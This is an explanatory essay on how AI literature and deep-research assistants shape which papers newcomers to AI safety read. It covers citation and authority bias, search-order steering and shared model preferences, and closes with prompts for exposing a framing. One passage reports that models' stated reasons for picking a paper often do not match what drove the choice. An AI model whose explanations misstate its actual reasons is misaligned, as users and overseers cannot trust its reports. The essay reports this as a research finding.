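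Not all AI tools favour highly cited work. *Unraveling the Ai2 Asta Scholarly Research Assistant Citation System* (Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa, 2026) describes Asta, a free assistant that searches Semantic Scholar by keywords in abstracts and by the meaning of passages from full papers. Asta ranks what it finds by how closely the text matches the question and keeps the 50 most relevant passages. The ranking described in the paper does not use citation counts.

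Popularity can still affect the result, because Asta may also cite papers mentioned in the passages it retrieves, and frequently cited papers are mentioned in more passages. When the researchers asked about the h-index, a measure of a researcher's citation record, Asta listed 30 relevant papers but cited 40, so at least ten came from outside that list.

Asta doesn't seem to rely on a small set of famous papers. A public dataset of its answers to 113,000 queries contains about 4 million citations to around 2 million publications, an average of about two each. A few papers could still have a large share of the citations.

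### Displayed signs of status

*Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models respond to status when the content stays the same. The researchers wrote 250 research questions on 25 computer science topics. For each question, they gave eight models ten candidate papers and asked each model to recommend one. The models received each paper's title, abstract, year, venue and citation count, along with its authors' names, institutions and h-indices.

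The researchers then repeated the questions with the same titles and abstracts but different signs of status. In one version, they swapped these signs between high-status and low-status papers. In the other, they gave some middling papers inflated citation counts, prestigious venues and institutions, and authors with high h-indices.

The swap changed 39% of recommendations. The rate was between 22% and 27% for the three strongest models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) and 63% for the small model Llama 3.1. Some of these changes are due to chance, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time. We don't know how many, because Jinadu and colleagues didn't measure how often a recommendation changed when the details stayed the same.

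It also isn't clear that the models consistently favoured papers with higher status. After the swap, only 41% of the changed recommendations moved towards a paper with higher displayed status. After the inflation, 68% did, but this fell to 51%, no different from chance, when the researchers defined status by citation count alone. A prestigious venue may therefore influence a model's recommendations more than a high citation count does.

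There is only weak evidence that stronger signs of status have a larger effect. The main experiment didn't raise a paper's status in steps. Models gave 52% of their recommendations to the high-status papers, which made up 30% of the candidates, but some of those papers may have been better answers. A pilot with three small models separated status from quality by showing ten copies of the same title and abstract with different details, such as venue and citation count. Raising a venue's prestige by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation) increased the odds of a recommendation by about 24%, and the same increase in citations raised them by about 10%. All the signs of status together helped only slightly in predicting which copy a model would pick.

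In the main experiment, inflated papers got 27.1% of recommendations, compared with 25.6% expected by chance. The three strongest models picked them slightly less often than chance. Chance is an imperfect benchmark, because models had picked middling papers less often than chance even with their real details. But those papers' share of all recommendations rose only from 20.8% to 22.8%, which also suggests a small effect.

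Jinadu and colleagues also tried two prompts meant to reduce the bias. The mild one told models not to consider fame, institutions, h-indices or citation counts. The strong one had more emphatic wording, added venues to the list, and told models to judge only by the abstract.

| Prompt | Recommendations changed by the swap | Explanations that mentioned status |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 44% | 32% |
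| Mild | 42% | 13% |
| Strong | 31% | 8% |

The strong prompt reduced the share of changed recommendations in all eight models. The mild prompt seemed to backfire in the three strongest models, where that share rose by about four percentage points on average. Neither prompt had much effect on how often recommendations changed when papers had inflated details. Both prompts reduced mentions of status more than they reduced changed recommendations, so a model's explanation that it chose a paper for its methods is weak evidence that it did.

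"LLM alignment" was one of the 25 topics, so this is one of the few measurements close to AI safety. The swap changed 27% of recommendations on that topic, the second-lowest share of any topic. Each topic had only ten questions, so alignment's low result may be due to chance.

Pasting in only titles and abstracts is a more reliable precaution than either prompt. It won't remove every shared preference, since *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that models still concentrated their citations on a few papers when they saw false author names, random years and no citation counts.

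### Evidence that AI search widens reading

The best evidence against a growing Matthew effect comes from what researchers read and cite. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang et al., 2025) uses records of 246 million views and downloads of arXiv papers, which show whether each visitor came from Google, Bing or elsewhere. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, the first widely used AI search tool. If it changed what people read, the papers people reached through Bing should have changed after that date in a way that those reached through Google didn't. The comparison with Google helps to rule out trends that affected everyone, such as a sudden interest in language models.

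Relative to Google users, Bing users opened books 26% more often after the release. The papers they opened were about two months newer and had fewer citations. The data cover everyone who arrived from Bing, including people who never used the chat, so the effect on those who did may have been larger.

The same researchers then looked at which works authors cite. They used a program to detect signs of AI-assisted writing in abstracts, and compared authors before and after their first such paper with authors who showed no signs of it. After adopting AI, authors cited 12% more books. Their references were about four and a half months newer and had about 2% fewer citations, or about 4% fewer on arXiv alone.

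These differences are small, and Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that AI caused them. An author might, for instance, start using AI when moving to a new topic, and cite different work because the topic changed. The program detects AI use in the writing of abstracts, so it can't show whether an author used AI to find papers. The analysis may also leave out core AI subjects, since the researchers excluded them from a related analysis of how much authors publish.

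*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) also found that AI-assisted papers cited more references, on a broader range of topics, than other recent papers. It notes that a broader bibliography isn't necessarily better, because some of the extra citations may be only weakly related to the argument. *Who Gets Seen in the Age of AI?* (2025), however, found that citation hierarchies between countries in computer science largely persisted after ChatGPT's release, with only three of 25 peripheral countries moving closer to the core.

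### Can both sets of findings be right?

These findings conflict with the memory experiments on newer and less-cited papers, but not really on books. GPT-4o also suggested more books than human authors cited, and books tend to collect more citations than articles.

Differences between older and newer models can't explain it. Bing Chat ran on GPT-4, the same model that strongly favoured famous papers in the first memory experiment. Newer models aren't obviously less biased. Of the six models in *Citing Less Critically*, the two newest, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.1, had the largest gaps.

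Search is a more likely explanation. GPT-4 working from memory could suggest only what it had learned in training, which favours papers that many other texts mention. Bing Chat could retrieve a paper because its text matched the question, even if hardly anyone had cited it.

The two kinds of research also use different comparisons. The memory experiments compare a model with experts writing about their own subject, while the Bing analysis compares Bing users with Google users. An AI search tool could lead people to less famous work than Google does, but more famous work than an expert would choose. The comparison with Google is probably more useful for newcomers, because they don't yet have an expert's knowledge of the literature.

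People also filter what the tools offer. The Bing records show which papers people chose to open, and authors choose which ones to cite. If 5% of an author's references came from the memory of a model with GPT-5.1's preferences, the typical citation count of the whole list would rise by about 7% (3.6^0.05 ≈ 1.07). Kusumegi and colleagues instead found a fall of about 2%. Either authors were taking very few references from a model's memory, or search was bringing in enough little-known papers to outweigh them.

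All their data are from before July 2024, and deep-research assistants came later. Orduña-Malea and Lopezosa recorded how many citations each of Asta's sources had received, but they asked only ten questions, all about the study of research itself, and didn't compare the sources with experts' choices. An assistant combines search with information from its model's training, so its results could be closer to either set of findings.

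### When the newest paper has no citations

In a young AI safety subfield, the most relevant paper for a newcomer may be a month old and have no citations. A model without search has no information about it if the model's training data ended before the paper came out. SurveyG would give it a ranking score of zero. Snowballing through reference lists, as in the test by Sahu and colleagues, can't reach it because no other paper cites it.

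Searching for papers that cite known work can find a new paper even if nobody has cited it yet. Corm's three-citation rule works this way, so such a paper could qualify for its database. A text-matching tool like Asta could also find a new paper once the paper is in its index.

If a search does return the paper, its low status may count against it, though probably not decisively. In Jinadu and colleagues' experiment, papers from 2024 to 2026 made up 20% of the candidates and 15% of the recommendations. Their scoring scale ranked arXiv preprints lowest for venue prestige, and much AI safety work appears on arXiv first. The experiment didn't include forum posts, which have no conference or journal.

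Citation counts are also a poor guide to importance within AI safety. If companies adopt a training method from an alignment paper, the paper may get thousands of citations from people with no interest in safety, while an important criticism of the method gets a dozen.

A newcomer can avoid much of this by making two requests, one for the papers that established the subfield and another for work from the past six months, whatever its citation count. To check the second list, they can open one or two of the founding papers in Google Scholar and sort the works that cite them by date. Any new papers that the tool missed are worth a look, especially if they disagree with the founding ones.

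## Do the tools fix a newcomer in one framing of a subfield?

The worry about framing lock-in is that a newcomer can check every citation in a generated review, add the newest papers and the missing forum posts, and still learn only one way of looking at a subfield.

The argument that these tools fix a newcomer in one framing has four premises. First, a newcomer's question already contains a framing, because it has to use some group's words. Second, the first documents an assistant finds steer its later searches. Third, other tools make similar choices, so switching tools doesn't help much. Fourth, the newcomer keeps the first framing, searching with its terms and judging new papers by where they fit in it. Researchers have tested the claims about steering and similar choices fairly directly, though not on AI safety literature. They know much less about what readers do afterwards.

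### The words in the question

Suppose two newcomers want to know how to test an AI system before trusting it. One asks an assistant how to tell whether a system is scheming, and will probably get work on deceptive models. The other asks how to tell whether a system is reliable, and will probably get work on robustness and software verification. They didn't choose between these literatures, because they didn't know there were two.

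As with "alignment" and "steerability", a tool that searches by meaning should narrow the gap. The problem may be worst for contested questions. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues found that deep-research tools gave highly one-sided answers to such questions, but that alone doesn't show that a question's wording decided which side the answer took.

### What the assistant reads first

In *Search Shapes Conclusions*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether early results steer later ones. They replaced the web search in Open Deep Research, an open-source assistant, with PERSPECTRUM, a fixed collection of documents for and against debatable claims. For each of 36 claims, they ran pairs of searches over the same documents, ranking the supporting documents first in one search and the opposing documents first in the other.

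Both searches in a pair began with the same query and used the same random draws, and the language model always gave the same reply to the same input, so they would have been identical without the change in order. By the fourth round, 63.9% of the pairs had different queries and 75% had picked different sequences of documents, which shows that early results steered this assistant.

The researchers also measured how the order affected the overall direction of the evidence. Each document had a score from −1 (against the claim) to +1 (for it), and they treated the average score of the documents read as the search's conclusion. After two documents, reversing the order moved that average by 0.58 points. In longer tests on the same claims, with different search programs, it moved by about one point.

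This is hard to notice. Suppose five papers report that probes of a model's internal activity can reliably detect deception, and five report that they can't. An assistant reads only four of the ten, all favourable, and concludes that the evidence supports probes. It cites all four accurately, so someone who checks every citation will find nothing wrong.

If the assistant picked its four papers at random, all four would be on the same side only about 5% of the time, because only ten of the 210 ways to choose four papers from these ten are one-sided. But suppose each paper after the first has an 80% chance of being on the first one's side. Then the chance that all four agree is 0.8³, or about 51%. The 80% is made up, but it shows how a moderate bias at each step can produce a one-sided report about half the time.

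There are several reasons to expect a weaker effect in ordinary use. Xiao and colleagues deliberately tilted the rankings, probably more than a normal search engine would. Their assistant ran on Qwen2.5-32B, a small model by current standards. Even with the tilt, the two searches in a pair chose the same document about two-thirds of the time. The researchers measured the conclusion by averaging document scores and didn't score the final reports. A model might mention a counterargument it learned in training even if no document it read contained one.

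The effect of document order also depends on the subject. On a collection of medical reviews called MS2, reversing the order moved the average by about 0.24 in one analysis and only 0.04 in another. Those documents were studies with graded results, many of which probably didn't clearly support either side. In AI safety, a request for a list of interpretability methods has no obvious sides, but the question of whether interpretability makes models safer does, and order could matter a lot there.

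Xiao and colleagues developed a correction that uses the documents an assistant read to estimate what the whole collection supports. On the PERSPECTRUM claims, it reduced the average error from 0.57 to 0.23, although a program that predicted each document's direction in advance did almost as well, at 0.24. The correction requires a list of every available document and the probability that the assistant would pick each one. Nobody has that information for the open web, so a newcomer can't use the correction to check a report.

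Changing how the assistant searches is more practical. Xiao and colleagues mention HypoSearch, a system that explores several directions before committing to one, and STORM, the prototype that simulates writers with different perspectives. Both address the cause of the steering problem, but a newcomer using a commercial assistant can do little to change how it searches beyond rewording the request.

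### Would another tool choose differently?

Asking a second tool as a precaution will help less if both tools prefer the same papers. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (August 2026) gives some reason to think they do. The researchers collected 120 real papers on knowledge distillation, a technique for training a small model to imitate a larger one. All had between 50 and 500 citations, so none was obscure or famous.

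Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each got 120 writing tasks. For each task, the model saw 30 papers drawn at random from the collection and could cite at most ten. It saw the real titles and abstracts, but with invented authors, randomly assigned years, and no journals or citation counts. This removed search rankings and most signs of status, so any remaining preference had to come mainly from the text.

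The twelve papers that each model cited most, a tenth of the collection, received between 23.3% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 30.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) of its citations. With random choices, the top twelve would get 15.6%, which is above 10% because they are whichever papers happened to be cited most. Each model also never cited between two and 20 of the papers, although it was given each of them about 30 times.

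Eight experts selected papers for 53 of the same tasks but didn't write anything, so the researchers also ran the models on those tasks with instructions to list papers without any prose.

| Who chose | Tasks | Share going to the top tenth | Share expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven models, writing | 120 | 23.3% to 30.2% | 15.6% |
| Eleven models, writing | 53 | 24.5% to 31.9% | 18.7% |
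| Eleven models, listing only | 53 | 22.9% to 34.5% | about 18.2% |
| Eight experts, listing only | 53 | 18.9% | 18.7% |

The models mostly preferred the same papers. The average correlation between two models' preferences was 0.65, where 1 means identical preferences and 0 means no relationship. After a correction for noise, models from different companies agreed almost as well as models from the same company (0.63 to 0.70, compared with 0.77 to 0.83). A newcomer who asks Claude and then Gemini therefore gets less than two independent opinions.

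Combining models only partly reduced the concentration. An equal mix of all eleven left 72% of the average model's excess over chance. The best mix the researchers found left about 55%, mainly by dropping the models with the strongest preferences. That was only slightly better than using the least concentrated model alone, which left about 60%.

The preference seems to depend on an abstract's meaning. When the researchers had models reword all the titles and abstracts, GPT-5 mini's preferences barely changed. When they moved an abstract to a different record, the preference moved with it. The models tended to favour papers about core methods and theory over applied ones, such as one on 3D object detection. If something similar happens in AI safety, a newcomer might hear more about a new interpretability method than about attempts to use one in a real product. That would affect their idea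 of what the subfield is for.

The comparison with experts is the weakest part of the experiment. One person did 41 of the 53 tasks, though the result was much the same without them. More importantly, the experts' choices were almost indistinguishable from random draws. The researchers calculate that the test could have missed a shared preference among the experts up to 7.5% as strong as the average model's. So the experts didn't share the models' preference, but we can't infer from their choices which papers a beginner should read. A consistent preference could be useful if it favoured papers that explain the basics well.

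The experiment also covers only one topic, and the models didn't search for anything. Real tools search different collections, so two of them could differ more than two models do here. The experiment doesn't measure whether models divide a subfield into the same categories, which matters more for framing. Arb Research's compilers were disappointed with a model's attempt to update their categories, but several models could still produce the same poor categories.

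The shared preference had an effect only when the ten-citation limit made a model leave out most of the papers. In trial runs without the limit, the models cited between 22 and 27 of the 30 papers, and their choices looked no more concentrated than chance would produce. The preference may well affect deep-research reports, which often have short reference lists, but a newcomer can ask for a longer list.

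### What readers do with the first map

The argument for lock-in depends on newcomers keeping the first framing they meet. The closest experiments compare learning from an AI summary with learning from a web search. Marketing professors Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun ran seven of them with 10,462 participants. According to Digital Scholarship's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), people who learned from a language model's summary tended to develop shallower knowledge than those who used web search, even when the results contained the same core facts. The researchers think this happens because people given a list of links have to find and combine sources themselves, while a summary does that for them.

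In one experiment, participants researched a topic with either a language model or web search, then wrote advice based on what they had learned. Another 1,501 people, who didn't know how the writers had done their research, rated the language-model group's advice as less helpful, less informative and less trustworthy, according to infoDOCKET's *New PNAS Nexus Journal Article AI Produces Shallower Knowledge Than Web Search* (2025). In *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search*, Melumad attributes this to how effortless the summaries feel.

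PsyPost's *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search* points out that participants' pay didn't depend on the quality of their advice. The early experiments also used hypothetical tasks, such as advising a friend, though the results held in later experiments on topics that mattered personally to the participants. Someone choosing a thesis topic has much more at stake and will usually go on to read some of the papers.

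Other evidence on learning is mixed. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes an experiment in which people using ChatGPT reported less mental effort than people using a search engine, but engaged with the research in less depth. In another experiment, students who used ChatGPT felt more engaged but did worse on a test than students who used traditional methods. *The calculator analogy*, however, summarizes four meta-analyses from 2025 that found generally positive effects of language models on learning. One found the strongest benefits for knowledge and skills, and smaller, more fragile benefits for autonomy. Autonomy is closer to what a newcomer needs to question a framing.

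None of this shows that readers get stuck in one framing. Shallow knowledge could make a newcomer less able to question a framing, but also less attached to it. Liu and colleagues found that models write fewer critical citations than human authors do, so a newcomer may also see little disagreement.

There is some evidence that people look more widely after they start using these tools. *Beyond Search* (Gholami, Firullo and colleagues, 2026) found that, after adopting language models, people visited a broader set of websites, increasingly combined the models with ordinary search, and spread their attention beyond a few dominant sites. These are associations in general browsing, and a person can visit twenty websites that all share a framing. But the findings are evidence against the idea that people just read one summary and stop.

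### Do whole fields narrow?

If many newcomers kept the same framing, a whole field could narrow. People often cite *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) as evidence that AI has this effect. The study covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, and got almost five times as many citations. But the AI papers covered a 4.63% smaller range of topics, and papers that cited the same AI paper were 22% less likely to cite one another.

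The researchers measured how much ground the papers covered by taking samples and using embeddings to find the distance from each sample's centre to its farthest paper. AI research was also more concentrated on a second measure, which tracked how evenly the papers were spread. The narrowing appeared in more than 70% of over 200 subfields.

Hao and colleagues mostly measured AI use that is unrelated to literature reviews. They identified AI research from titles and abstracts, and the most common methods were data-analysis techniques such as support vector machines and convolutional neural networks. Language models also appear on the list, but as research methods. A biologist who used a deep-research assistant to find papers and didn't mention it would count as not having used AI.

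Hao and colleagues' preferred explanation is also specific to data analysis. They found that AI research concentrates where data are plentiful, which has little to do with which papers a newcomer reads first. They excluded computer science, where most AI safety research is, and say they can't fully establish cause and effect. Their results are a reason to watch for narrowing in AI safety, but not evidence that literature tools cause it.

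AlphaFold, an AI tool that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have drawn scientists towards neglected subjects. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that after its release, basic research on proteins with no known structure rose by 15% to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures. They found no such shift in early drug development. AlphaFold supplied information where there had been none, and a literature tool might do the same for an outsider by explaining an unfamiliar subfield. The best evidence on reading itself is still Kusumegi and colleagues' finding that people who came to papers through Bing's AI search opened slightly newer and less-cited ones.

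The citation experiment also simulated a literature filling up with generated papers. Over eleven further rounds, eight of the models wrote papers that were added to the pool for the next round. The models' shared preference didn't get stronger over these rounds, and they agreed much less about the generated papers (a correlation of 0.20) than about the real ones (0.68). However, being cited didn't make a paper more likely to appear again in the simulation, as it would in a search engine that ranks by citations.

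### People impose framings too

Human-written surveys and mentors also give newcomers a particular framing of a subfield. A supervisor who works on scheming, for example, will probably recommend papers on scheming. A useful evaluation of AI tools would therefore compare how easily newcomers find a second framing with a tool and with a person.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, show that a careful human review can give a very different picture from the forums. On 1 November 2023, they searched Web of Science and Scopus, which cover mainly peer-reviewed work. Their query combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They also followed citations from 11 influential works to find more papers. After screening about 2,800 candidates, they kept 383.

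They sorted these papers by the kind of risk each addresses. The largest group concerns noise and outliers, for example a classifier that fails when its training data contain wrong labels. The next largest concerns a lack of monitoring and includes research on explaining what models do. The smallest of the eight groups is "undesirable behavior", which covers existential risk and systems that resist correction or tamper with their own rewards.

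Someone who started with this review would think of AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, continuous with work on aircraft and power stations. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue for this view, and they think defining the field by existential risk puts off researchers who care about safety for other reasons. Someone who started on LessWrong, which emphasizes doom, would get nearly the opposite impression.

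Much of the difference comes from choices made before anyone read a paper. Including "robust" in the query brings in a large literature on noisy data that many alignment researchers wouldn't consider part of their field. Leaving out forums removes much of the theory. The small "undesirable behavior" category in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's collection also understates how much of it deals with alignment, because they put the mismatch between a system's goals and human preferences under "lack of control enforcement".

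Their review has an advantage over most generated ones because it shows how they arrived at this picture. They give the query and the date, and say that leaving out LessWrong and the Alignment Forum limits their results. A deep-research report may not reveal that its searches all used one group's vocabulary.

The argument for the tools is that they can cheaply give a newcomer a second picture of a subfield. In *Can AI Write a Useful Philosophical Literature Review?*, Himmelreich and Meyer make this argument for PhilLit, a tool they built for philosophers. It searches philosophy sources and general scholarly indexes, then writes a 3,000- to 4,000-word overview organized around the main debates and positions, with a bibliography. A review typically costs $9 to $13. Himmelreich and Meyer argue that a user can direct PhilLit to neglected topics or underrepresented traditions because it doesn't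 depend on one person's network of colleagues.

A commenter on their post worried about bias towards prestigious work, and about a tool that tells people "these are the important pieces – everything else can be ignored". Himmelreich replied that PhilLit has no safeguards against such bias, but that it probably improves on asking peers and relying on citations, which have larger biases. That prediction is plausible, but the two studies meant to test the tool hadn't begun when they published the post.

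Users can direct a tool to a neglected tradition only if they know it exists. A philosopher moving between specialities often does, but a newcomer to AI safety who has only heard of alignment can't ask for the safety-engineering view by name. The choice of sources also limits the tool. PhilLit searches only academic databases, partly to keep out sources such as obscure Reddit posts. A tool with the same rule for AI safety would exclude most forum research.

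Another commenter, Daniel Weltman, recommended asking an expert for suggestions, since most would be flattered and the exchange might start a professional relationship. A good mentor can also notice when a student has misunderstood a term or missed one side of a dispute, problems the student is unlikely to ask a tool about. But not everyone entering AI safety knows an expert, and few experts will write out the case for three rival views of their own subfield. An AI assistant will do that in minutes. Kusumegi and colleagues suggest that language models could also help outsiders get past a discipline's jargon, though they leave this for future research.

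A newcomer who makes only one request is probably at least as likely to see just one framing as someone who reads a single human survey. Newcomers can do better than either by asking for rival framings and reading some of the papers behind them, provided the rivals are real.

### Prompts that expose a framing

The prompts below are for use after a first report. It is best to run each one in a new conversation and paste in only what it needs, so that the first report doesn't influence the second.

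| Prompt | What it may expose |
|---|---|
| "List the terms that different research communities use for this problem. Search for each term separately, and tell me which papers only one of them found." | Work that the first report missed because of its vocabulary |
| "Describe three published ways of dividing up this subfield, with a source for each. Which papers fit badly in each one?" | Categories that come from one survey or research group |
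| "Write the reading list that a well-informed critic of this approach would give a beginner." | Objections and failed experiments |
| "What do most of these papers assume without testing? Has anyone tested it?" | Shared assumptions, such as the belief that understanding a model makes it safer |
| "List every relevant paper you found, including those you would leave out of a short report." | Papers that dropped out because the list was short |

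No one seems to have published tests of these prompts on AI safety literature, or of their effect on how newcomers think about a subfield. The experiments described above indirectly support some of the prompts. Xiao and colleagues found that a search that began with opposing documents led to different queries and evidence, which is a reason to expect the critic's list to turn up something new. The trial runs in *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* support asking for a longer list, although the models were choosing from papers they already had.

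In the same experiment, half the writing tasks were short reviews and half were position pieces, and each model preferred nearly the same papers for both. Asking for an essay or a debate instead of a review may therefore change the style of the text more than its sources. The prompts in the table are meant to change what the assistant looks for.

A model asked for three framings of a subfield may also invent two of them if researchers use only one. Asking for critics can likewise make a fringe objection look like a major dispute. Asking for a published source helps, as long as the newcomer opens it. For AI safety as a whole, it is safer for the newcomer to supply the framings. They can give the assistant Arb Research's agendas and the eight risk types in *AI Safety for Everyone*, and ask it to sort the same papers both ways. Papers that are central in one scheme but have no obvious place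 in the other show where the framings differ.

Because results vary from run to run, it also helps to repeat the original question in a new conversation without any of these prompts. If the repeat brings in as many new authors, terms and objections as asking for a critic's list does, the critic prompt probably isn't adding much.
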